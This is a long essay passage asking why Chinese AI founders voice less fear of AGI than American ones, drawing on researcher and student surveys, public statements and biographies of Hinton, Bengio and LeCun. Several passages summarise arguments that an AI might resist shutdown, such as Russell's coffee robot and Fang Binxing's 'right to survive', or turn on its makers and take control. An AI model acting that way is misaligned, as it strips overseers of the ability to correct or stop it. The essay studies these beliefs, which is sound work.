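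Lin Junyang, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, used the words "dangerous question" when the panel's moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese team would lead the world in three to five years. Lin remarked that one isn't supposed to pour cold water at such an event, then put the chance at 20 per cent and called even that optimistic. His response shows that speakers feel pressure to sound positive but can resist it on a subject that touches national pride. ChinaTalk cut about half of the transcript when translating it, so the absence of other remarks about danger from the English version proves little.

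In July 2026, several American experts on Chinese technology went to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, China's largest AI event, and spoke privately with people from labs and regulators. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, conclude that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules rather than as a research priority of their own. Those rules mostly cover information security and politically sensitive content. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote this part, found that loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities. He reports that the labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several.

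A lab's priorities may not reflect its beliefs, since a lab with too few chips might neglect a danger that it takes seriously. Several people told Graylin that if America really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because labs short of it are more likely to cut corners. They had an obvious interest in saying so. But they also described the Chinese government's existing rules as burdensome, which is a riskier thing to tell an American visitor than that AI might be dangerous. As on Wang's tour, people spoke frankly about awkward subjects and still gave little sign of fearing the AI they were building. However, a lab that dislikes regulation would have reason to play down a danger that could bring more of it, even in private.

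Paul Triolo, who wrote another part of the same report, was more impressed by how much had changed within a year. Xi Jinping opened the conference with a speech that dealt partly with AI safety, and a leading safety researcher joked that he could have written that part himself. The Chinese word for safety, 安全, also means security, and officials had long used it mostly for public order. Triolo thought their usage was beginning to shift towards the risks Western researchers discuss.

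Xi's speech is a rough test of the political explanation. If founders kept quiet because the subject was off limits, they should have said more once Xi raised it himself. China's standards body issued its own warning in September. Yet senior Chinese AI executives have generally not called for slower development as a safety measure, as Mint noted that month, and none of the four founders is known to have endorsed the fear behind the American proposal. A few months is a short time, and by then the fear had become linked to American companies that wanted tighter controls on China. Still, simple fear of punishment looks like a weaker explanation in late 2026 than it did in 2021. The founders may also be quiet for commercial reasons, or because they aren't very worried.

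### Why scientists speak when executives do not

Several senior Chinese scientists have publicly warned about losing control of AI, including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who co-wrote the 2024 article in *Science*. Zeng Yi's research group in Beijing studies catastrophic and even existential risks and has built a set of tests for them, ForesightSafety Bench, according to Graylin and colleagues. In Hong Kong in December 2026, Xue Lan of Tsinghua cautioned that companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set.

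Afra Wang's social contract would explain this, because it leaves the large questions to the state and the academics it funds. A professor who advises the government on AI risk is doing his job. He has no customers to frighten or share price to protect, and he gains standing abroad by joining international talks on safety. A founder who said the same thing would have to explain to his investors why he was still building the technology.

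The contrast counts against any theory that Chinese culture or engineering education makes the danger hard to conceive, since these scientists had the same education as the founders and taught some of them. But it doesn't prove that the founders share the scientists' fears. People who worry about AI may choose to study it rather than start companies. A founder busy with funding and chips may also never think about the danger.

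Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua pioneer of robot learning, described such a division of labour in his closing speech at AGI-Next. He distinguished three kinds of AI: systems that act, which already exist; systems that can bear responsibility, which will be very hard to build; and systems with conscious experience, which people fear most. He said people who run companies "may not need to think that far ahead" and could concentrate on the first two. But he wanted everyone to consider alignment, the problem of making AI follow human intentions and values. He doubted that humans are the right standard for a machine, because they can be greedy and deceitful. He thought it was most important to govern the people who build and use AI.

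Tang Jie, a professor and founder who had convened the summit, told the same audience that machines might one day become conscious, and that self-awareness in AI was possible and worth exploring. In the published translation, Tang treats as a research goal the prospect that Zhang presents as a reason for anxiety.

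## What surveys show about belief in the two countries

If Chinese founders share the American fear of AGI but keep quiet about it, Chinese people in the same field should report about as much worry as Americans in anonymous surveys. A gap in the anonymous answers would suggest that the beliefs themselves differ. The best-known surveys are only an indirect test, because they covered AI researchers, students and the general public, not chief executives.

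Researchers are the closest substitute for founders. They have the same training, and some founders, such as Tang Jie, were professors first. But fear of AGI can lead people to start an AI company or to stay away, so founders could be more or less worried than their colleagues. Students at the top Chinese universities are a weaker substitute because few will ever run a lab, although Lambert met many students among the core contributors to Chinese models. The public mostly judges the AI products it uses, and its opinions are better evidence about a founder's audience than about the founder.

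### How soon researchers expect human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran the 2016 survey with Bostrom's institute at Oxford. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports replies from 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted. The researchers asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They called this "high-level machine intelligence", and it is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI.

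Respondents gave either the years by which they thought this would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely, or its probability within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 per cent after 45 years for the whole group, 30 years for respondents from Asia and 74 years for North Americans. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years, or roughly 2044) and the United States (76 years, or roughly 2092).

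The gap remained after Grace and colleagues adjusted for seniority, citations, gender and the form of the question. A North American's forecast was about 2.9 times as far in the future as an Asian's. But the survey classed people by where they took their first degree, so a Tsinghua graduate working at Google in California would have counted as Chinese. Many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad.

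The wording of the question affected forecasts even more than the region did. Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group when machines would be able to take over particular jobs. Asians and North Americans nearly agreed on truck drivers, at about 10 years, but North Americans put retail sales staff 20 years away and Asians 10. For AI researchers, North Americans forecast 124 years and Asians 109. The Asian group as a whole therefore expected machines to beat people at every task in 30 years, but to need 109 years to replace AI researchers, whose work is one of those tasks. Different people may have answered the two questions, but the gap is still a reason not to treat "28 years" as a precise record of Chinese opinion.

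The direction of the gap has been more stable than its size. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 wave, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Those with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier gap of 44 years, which was between Asians and North Americans only. The peer-reviewed version, published under the same title in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), confirms that Asians gave significantly earlier forecasts than North Americans in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

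These results count against one simple explanation for Chinese calm about AGI risk, which is that people trained in China think human-level AI is too far away to worry about. They also fit poorly with Afra Wang's "faith gap", though she was writing about superintelligence and about people working in China, many of whom never publish at these conferences.

In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers who know the Chinese scene described views closer to hers, with widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China had raised the idea on the social network Weibo and found that "people don't think it's possible". The professor added that Chinese AI companies focus on applications and just want to make some money. Interviewees from Germany and Britain described similar doubts, so Silicon Valley may be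 the exception rather than China. The interviewers consider the comparison speculative because it depends on a handful of people.

A researcher can expect machines to match people by 2045 and still doubt that they will then quickly surpass them. This matters because much of Bostrom's worry is about a sudden leap. The 2023 survey asked about such a leap, and the median respondent worldwide thought the argument for it had about an even chance of being broadly right.

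### How dangerous researchers think it is

The 2023 survey asked about danger in two ways. First, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Grace and colleagues give the median answers by region of first degree:

| Outcome for humanity | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% |
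| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |

Asian respondents were a little more hopeful overall, but they gave the worst outcome the same chance. Respondents were also asked directly how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent among Asians and 5 per cent among North Americans and Europeans.

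The second result is easy to exaggerate. People tend to give round numbers when they estimate small risks, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent if only a few respondents answer differently. "Asia" also includes India, Japan and South Korea. It is safest to conclude that researchers educated in Asia do not appear less afraid of extinction than those educated in America.

That is a problem for the broadest form of the lineage explanation, in which American researchers in general absorbed a fear that Chinese researchers never encountered. It is less of a problem for a narrower form, because most American AI researchers have never belonged to a rationalist or effective altruist circle. Their median of 5 per cent is well below the figure of more than 10 per cent within ten years that Hubinger gave at Anthropic, so the outspoken American executives are not simply repeating what their profession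 thinks. They may be more worried because of the networks, or because they can see what the newest systems do.

Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median chance of extinction of 9 per cent, against 5 per cent for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about the question may raise people's estimates, but people who are already worried may also think about it more. Severin Field's survey of experts tests the effect of exposure more directly, because it asked how familiar they were with ideas about AI safety.

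Several AI researchers object that the AI Impacts survey produces the fear it is meant to measure. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American scientific association for AI, says he declined to take part because many questions were written from a "doomer" perspective. He thought almost any answer would support alarm once respondents had to assume a machine that beats humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face complained that AI Impacts had left out the conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations.

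The critics also object to the funding. Open Philanthropy, which had also funded OpenAI, paid for the 2023 survey, and MacAskill and Tallinn are thanked in the paper for their help. The survey is therefore partly a product of the networks whose influence is in question. Katja Grace, who leads the work, replied that AI researchers ought to be asked in at least one survey whether they consider extinction a serious possibility. She added that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting it, and that her colleagues disagree among themselves.

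Grace's team addressed doubts about the sample better than doubts about the wording. It offered respondents $50, and its invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. The team then compared random samples of people who had and hadn't replied. People in Asia were 84 per cent as likely to respond as the average researcher, a small shortfall. Industry researchers were only 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which matters more here because they are closest to the executives. But academics and industry researchers in the survey gave the same median chance of extinction, 5 per cent.

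Critics have a strong case that question wording affects the answers, and Grace and colleagues supply some of the evidence. They cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was put. The lowest estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of other rare events. Biased wording could easily raise everyone's answers, but it can't so easily explain a difference between regions, because Asians and North Americans answered the same questions, unless wording has a stronger effect on people new to the subject.

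For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, asking in an open question what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named problems of alignment or control. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by careless misuse and misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues think their results correct the impression that the AI Impacts surveys leave, and argue that asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain they are.

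The two results are compatible, because a person may put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Together, the results suggest that many researchers accept catastrophe as a possibility when asked, but few think of it first. Lambert's hosts in Beijing may have been less unusual than they seemed to him. However, the open survey is a poor guide to China. It was only in English, and 8 per cent of respondents who named their country worked in China, compared with 25 per cent in the United States.

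### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

Between 18 and 20 April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. They recruited on the "Treehole" forums, which only current students of each university can enter, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan through WeChat. About 60 per cent were men, which Corvino and Li think is close to the real proportion. The students chose to take part, so they are not a random sample.

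Corvino and Li borrowed many of their questions from American polls by YouGov and by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism. They also compared their results with an international poll by Ipsos. None of these comparisons is exact.

| Topic | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agree | 35% (Ipsos, 2022) | Ipsos asked about benefits and drawbacks |
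| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agree | 44% very or somewhat likely (YouGov, 2023) | Agreement against likelihood |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% agree | 67% at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities, 2023) | "Moderately likely" is easier to accept |
| Little or no worry about AI in daily life | 49% | 72% (Rethink Priorities, 2023) | Same wording, translated |
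| Support for a six-month pause | 35% | 51% to 61% (both American polls, 2023) | Chinese students answered a year later |

The students were also younger and better educated than the average American adult, and a year of rapid progress separated the surveys. A poll of students at Stanford and MIT would have been a much better comparison. Differences of a few points in the table are meaningless, but a gap as large as that between 17 and 44 per cent probably reflects a real difference. Even so, Rethink Priorities got lower American figures than YouGov when it asked about extinction within a fixed number of years.

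Asian-educated researchers expect human-level AI sooner than their American colleagues do, but the students seem less sure than American adults that AI will ever be more intelligent than people. Students at Tsinghua, a more technical university than Peking University, reported greater familiarity with AI than students there but were less inclined to expect it to surpass humans.

Most students were calm about the danger of AI. When Corvino and Li asked them to rank possible causes of human extinction, they put AI with the wrong goals last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also ranked it last when Rethink Priorities asked them an almost identical question. The low ranking therefore can't explain why American executives talk about extinction and Chinese executives don't.

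In a second ranking, of the AI risks that concerned them most, 27 per cent of students put surveillance and loss of privacy first. Existential risk got the second most first-place votes, ahead of misinformation and inequality. So students who thought AI less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction still treated extinction as one of the more serious risks of AI. The idea is clearly familiar to them, whether from Bostrom, the news or Liu Cixin.

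Contrary to the usual pattern, more of the Chinese students than of the American adults were worried about how AI might affect their own lives, perhaps because the students were about to look for jobs. Eighty-five per cent of the students also agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI. A person can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still worry about it and want strict rules.

### General optimism in the two countries

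The difference is largest and most consistent in polls that put the same question to the public in both countries. In the 2022 Ipsos poll, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, the highest share in any country surveyed, against 35 per cent of Americans. In 2024, Ipsos found 83 and 39 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a worldwide share of 59 per cent in 2025, up from 55 per cent a year earlier, and again places China among the most optimistic countries, along with Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore.

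The gap was already wide before ChatGPT existed, so recent warnings about superintelligence can't have caused it. A specifically Chinese cause is also unlikely, given the other countries on the list. Thailand and Indonesia have no equivalent of China's industrial party or Jack Ma, and Singapore's engineers read English-language forums as easily as Californians do. People in fast-growing Asian economies may have seen new technology improve their lives more often.

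Optimism about AI products is also weak evidence about whether someone believes in AGI risk. Among the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 5 per cent chance. Amodei similarly expects AI to cure diseases but fears losing control of it. A poll that finds Chinese people cheerful about AI therefore does not show how many of them share his fear. It does suggest that the Chinese public would be less ready than the American public to agree with an executive who warned of catastrophe. Most Americans already see more drawbacks than benefits in AI, or are at least unsure.

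### Whether Chinese respondents hide their views

Chinese respondents may give safe answers even in an anonymous survey. The students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, and Chinese law ties WeChat accounts to real identities. Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of the authorities could have affected the answers and that they could do little to control for it. They consider the question on regulation political, along with one on whether AI can develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Most students took Beijing's preferred position on both.

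Political scientists measure this kind of concealment with list experiments. People in one group might see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in a second group do the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one. Nobody reveals which statements they agree with, but the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, that share is about 30 per cent.

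Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used list experiments in an online survey in China in 2019 and found that direct questions inflated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. Direct surveys routinely show more than 90 per cent of Chinese citizens supporting the government, but list experiments that Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported in 2024 put the share between 50 and 70 per cent.

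Many Chinese respondents can therefore hide their views when a survey asks about the Party. Answering honestly about whether machines could threaten humanity is much less dangerous. For the Chinese students' 17 per cent to rise to the American 44 per cent, about 27 per cent of them would have had to hide their fear, slightly more than the share that hid doubts about the regime. That seems unlikely, because Chinese newspapers discuss the subject openly.

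The students' other answers also suggest that they were somewhat frank. They named surveillance as their greatest concern about AI, although it is a more delicate subject in China than superintelligence. Some may have been thinking of surveillance by companies or foreign governments, but a student anxious to please the authorities could easily have chosen misinformation instead. More than a third supported a worldwide pause on large AI systems, although Beijing has made AI central to its economic plans.

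Self-censorship would affect the results for researchers differently. If some respondents in China hid their fear of extinction from AI Impacts, the true Asian median would be higher than 10 per cent, and the gap with North America would grow. A list experiment on AI risk among engineers at Chinese and American labs would be far more informative than any of these surveys, and it would need only a few harmless statements and one about catastrophe.

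### What Chinese experts say in public

Besides surveys, there are statements that experts make under their own names. These can show that an idea circulates in China and that people can express it, but not how many people hold it. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected such statements from both countries. For China, they began by searching for 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence"), which led them to other terms, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment".

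The whole American argument for AGI risk also appears in Chinese sources. Fang Binxing, a computer scientist often called the father of China's internet firewall, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive." Zeng Yi asked why a superintelligence should treat humans kindly if it saw them the way humans see ants. Ya-Qin Zhang compared AI to nuclear technology and thought humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium. Computer scientists argued in a Peking University paper that if an intelligence explosion occurs, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic."

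That last phrase resembles a chapter title in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, "Is the default outcome doom?" The scientists were clearly using a singularitarian concept, though the resemblance doesn't prove that they had read him. At least some Chinese academics had taken up the networks' ideas by 2024, and no censor had stopped them from publishing.

Wasil and Durgin describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and left out the debate over whether those risks are plausible, so their method can't show how small the minority is. The same search in any large country would probably find a dozen alarming quotations.

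Their choice of speakers also limits what the collection can show about executives. For China, they gave priority to officials and the academics who advise them, the people allowed to discuss such things under the social contract Afra Wang describes. The Americans they quote include a chief executive, Amodei, testifying to the Senate, while the Chinese individuals they quote on the dangers are all academics. A fair comparison of executives would require gathering everything the heads of the main labs in both countries have said about AGI over the same years, and counting the speeches that dismiss the danger or never mention it along with the warnings.

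## People whose beliefs do not match their exposure

A person's history can sometimes show how they came to fear AGI, which survey averages can't. Its dates may show whether they encountered the networks before or after they began to worry. The most informative people are those who came to fear AGI independently of the networks and those who knew the networks well but remained unworried.

### Warnings before the networks existed

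In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing told a discussion club in Manchester that thinking machines would probably soon surpass people, since they would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He took this idea from Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that destroyed its machines for fear that they would evolve to surpass their makers. Fiction helped Turing express his fears, though it apparently did little to shape those of Musk or Amodei.

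Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, reasoned from an actual program, which by 1960 had learned to beat its author at draughts. He argued that a machine that learns can act in ways its designers never foresaw, and so quickly that they may notice too late to interfere. He wrote in *Science* that people had therefore better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Yudkowsky made much the same point about goals four decades later.

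I. J. Good worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. In the 1965 paper that introduced the "intelligence explosion", he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought humanity's survival depended on building one soon. He had changed his mind by 1998, according to the writer James Barrat, who found a private autobiographical note from that year. Good now suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction", and that competition between countries would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

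So people can come to fear superhuman machines by thinking about them, without a network to persuade them. Turing and Good were friends and may count as one case, but Wiener reached his warning independently. The papers were famous and easy to find, but hardly any AI researchers took up their warnings for the next forty years. Turing and Wiener had no followers who organised around the danger, paid others to study it or told founders about it in person. The networks may explain why so many people in one place came to hold the belief, though they didn't originate it.

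### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio said publicly that they had changed their minds about the dangers of AI.

Hinton left Google that spring so that he could speak freely. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, and no longer thought so. He had spent years trying to make computers learn more like brains, but he now suspected that computers already had the better method. One reason was that large language models hold far more knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. The other was that thousands of copies of a model can each be trained on different data and then combine their connection strengths, which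 gives every copy what all of them learned. People can only pass on knowledge slowly, in words.

Hinton had met Bostrom eight years earlier. A New Yorker profile of Bostrom from November 2015 describes the two men at a meeting of the Royal Society in London, where Hinton said he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. He was already gloomy about it, but his worry was that governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hearing about superintelligence from its best-known theorist didn't make him give up his work or campaign against the danger, but the new machines later did.

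Bengio's account is similar. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but cut his estimate to between five and 20 years after trying ChatGPT. He has said he already knew the arguments about losing control, partly from his students and from Russell's *Human Compatible*, but hadn't taken them to heart. He wrote in August 2023 that it is painful to think one's life's work could be harmful, and that researchers tend to protect themselves from the thought. By then he had told a Senate committee that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years", in testimony that Wasil and Durgin quote.

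Both men's accounts fit Bayes' theorem better than they fit selection or simple influence. Selection doesn't fit because both were famous long before they joined the worried side, and simple influence doesn't fit well because they had heard the argument for years without acting on it. They had learned from the arguments what would be dangerous, and the evidence of 2023 persuaded them that it might happen in their lifetimes. Both were explaining themselves after the event, and people aren't always right about why they changed their minds. But if they are right, someone who had never heard the argument might have been just as impressed by ChatGPT without being alarmed.

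Engineers in Beijing and Hangzhou could observe almost everything that impressed Hinton and Bengio in 2023, because the evidence was public and some of these engineers were building similar systems. LeCun was building them too, and he had known both men for decades.

### Well informed and unconvinced

LeCun put the chance of catastrophe at less than 1 per cent when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He has argued at length with people who worry about it. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. They argued that humans have that wish because they evolved in competing groups, and that a machine will have it only if somebody builds it in.

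Stuart Russell replied in a public exchange on Facebook that October. He argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun answered that nobody would be foolish enough to build such a machine without other objectives to protect people, and that engineers would fix faults as they found them. Both men accept the reasoning about the robot but disagree on whether people will get a chance to correct it, which is the question Bostrom's "treacherous turn" addresses. More reading would not settle this, since each already knows the other's view.

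Mark Zuckerberg has heard the argument for AGI risk from some of its most persuasive advocates. Hassabis and his partners presented their conditions to him when he tried to buy DeepMind. In November 2014, the New York Times later reported, he invited Musk to dinner at his Palo Alto house, where he, LeCun and other colleagues tried to talk Musk out of his fear. Neither side persuaded the other. Zuckerberg said in 2017 that people who invent doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". His view had changed little by 2026, when he held that each company should look after its own precautions.

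The investor Marc Andreessen set out his reasons in a June 2023 essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He called the idea that it might decide to kill humanity a "profound category error". Nathan Lambert used almost the same words to describe how researchers in Beijing reacted to his questions. So the instrumentalist view of technology is also held in California, by a man who has read a great deal of what people worried about AI have written. Andreessen despises that writing and has called the people behind it a cult.

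Thiel had the longest exposure of the four. He funded Yudkowsky's institute when almost nobody else would, and the two knew each other well. At the Oxford Union in January 2023, he complained that people in Yudkowsky's circle had once looked forward to the future but had become something like Luddites. He told the columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that he expected AI to be about as important as the internet, and that he worried more about technological stagnation. He also fears the remedy that some of his former friends propose, a world government powerful enough to stop dangerous technology, and thinks it would be worse than the technology.

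Commercial interest may also explain some of this, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and LeCun worked for one. But Altman and Amodei have at least as much money at stake, and both warn about the risk. These four men show that exposure isn't enough to produce the belief, but it could still make the belief more likely, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it.

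How people met the argument may matter too. Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays and then sought him out, whereas Zuckerberg encountered the same ideas as terms in a negotiation and as criticism of his company. Someone who goes looking for an argument is already partly willing to accept it, so some of what looks like influence is selection, and biographies alone can't separate the two.

### Field's survey of experts

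A survey can at least cover people who are not famous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of how well AI experts knew the safety community's ideas and how worried they were. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came through a Cambridge fellowship that Field also attended.

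His measure of familiarity is close to a measure of exposure, because two of its four safety terms come directly from the networks. "Instrumental convergence" is Bostrom's name for the reasoning behind Russell's coffee robot, extended to almost any goal. "Coherent extrapolated volition" is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. The other two terms are the alignment problem and "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

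| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it fairly well or better |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Many people with years of training in AI have thus barely encountered the central argument for AGI risk. The abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results this is the share who knew the idea at least fairly well.

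Respondents fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control. Respondents who knew more of the safety terms leaned towards the second view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field thinks scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

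The relationship is weak, however. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and calling catastrophic risks overstated is −0.23. Squared, this means that familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. And the safety researchers could have produced most of it by themselves. When a small group differs from everyone else on two measures, the group alone creates a correlation of

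r = p(1 − p) × Δx × Δy / (sₓ × sᵧ)

where p is the group's share of the sample, Δx and Δy are its distances from the rest on the two measures, and sₓ and sᵧ are the overall spreads. Safety researchers made up 9.3 per cent of Field's sample. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, which implies an average of about 3.29 for the others, and the overall spread was 1.19. Suppose that they were two points ahead in familiarity and that the spread there was 1.3, which are plausible guesses. Then

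0.093 × 0.907 × 2 × (−1.72) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19

This would account for nearly all of the reported figure even if familiarity and worry were unrelated among the academics and engineers. People who take up a fellowship in AI safety have usually already decided that AI might be unsafe, and they learn the vocabulary afterward.

Even a strong correlation between exposure and belief would not show whether the exposure caused the belief. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 engineers fear AGI, and that 100 of the 1,000 join a forum. In the first case, 60 of the worried engineers join, along with 40 of the other 900, and nobody changes their mind. In the second, people join at random, so ten members are worried at the start, and another 50 become worried because of what they read there. Either way, a survey would show that 60 per cent of the forum's members are worried. Yet the total number of worried engineers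 stays at 100 in the first case and rises to 150 in the second.

The difference matters for China. If networks only bring worried people together, a country without them should have just as many worried engineers, isolated from one another, whereas if networks persuade people, it should have fewer. The AI Impacts surveys fit the first possibility better, at least for ordinary researchers, because those educated in Asia were no less afraid of extinction than those educated in America.

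Field also ran an experiment to test directly whether reading warnings changes people's beliefs. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings: Russell on the fear of misaligned AI, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of superintelligence, or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Those who read the warnings became slightly more concerned, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

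Only 87 people reached the second set of ratings, about 22 for each reading. If individual changes had a typical spread of one point, two groups of this size would have to differ by about 0.6 points on the five-point scale to show with confidence that the reading mattered. Five minutes with one text would rarely change an expert's rating that much. Bengio had known the argument for several years before it persuaded him. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that people easily adopt this belief just by reading about it, which is a reason not to expect that "AI 2027" persuaded many of its million Chinese readers.

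### Two founders and an engineer on LessWrong

Liang Wenfeng studied electronic engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. Published accounts of his life record no study or work abroad and no contact with the three networks. Yet in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 暗涌, he said that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. He was as confident as many people in San Francisco were at the time. He evidently didn't need Yudkowsky or Bostrom to believe in AGI, which counts against the TESCREAL thesis.

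He is a much less useful test of risk belief because nobody outside his circle knows what he thinks about the risk. In *Topology of "China AI"*, H, who doesn't work at DeepSeek, says that the company's public statements need approval from the Communist Party's propaganda department in Hangzhou. He considers such arrangements normal for a city's most valued company. The nearest thing to a public warning from DeepSeek came in November 2025, when Chen Deli, one of its senior researchers, told an internet conference in Wuzhen that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, referring to jobs rather than loss of control.

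Yang Zhilin of Moonshot had far more contact with America. After Tsinghua he took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, finishing in 2019, and he worked with researchers at Google and Facebook. But he may not have had contact with rationalists or effective altruists, who were concentrated in and around San Francisco at the time. According to Wang, Yang says *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), by the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, shaped his thinking about language models.

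Deutsch gives readers reasons to be calm. He argues that every evil comes from a lack of knowledge, so people can, given time, solve any problem that the laws of physics allow. He thinks slowing down to avoid danger is itself dangerous, because only new knowledge may be able to prevent the next disaster. He also holds that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. On this view, a machine might think faster than people, but it couldn't be as far beyond them as they are beyond ants, a comparison Zeng Yi has used. Yang's remark in January 2026 that fear must not halt progress resembles Deutsch's view, although Yang was quoting a conversation with his company's model.

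Yang may have picked the book because it suited what he already believed. But his case shows that the Anglo-American literature on the future contains a developed argument against fearing AGI as well as one for it. A Chinese founder can read seriously in English, think hard about where AI is leading, and end up agreeing with Deutsch rather than Bostrom.

H has more everyday contact with the rationalists than either founder. He studied in California and debates on LessWrong daily, and Afra Wang writes that apart from geography he could be any engineer at Anthropic or Google. If exposure reliably produced the belief, he would expect a catastrophe, but in their long conversation he never says whether he does. He started spending time on LessWrong after ChatGPT appeared because the technology excited him, and he remembers debates there about what the transformer, the design behind language models,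 represents. A person can use the rationalists' forum because it has the best technical discussion available without sharing its central worry, much as Wang Xing took Thiel's business advice without the rest of his ideas.

### Scientists who did warn, and what they had read

The Chinese scientists who have warned about losing control of AI are the worst fit for a simple contrast between the two countries. Some of them clearly got the argument from the networks' books.

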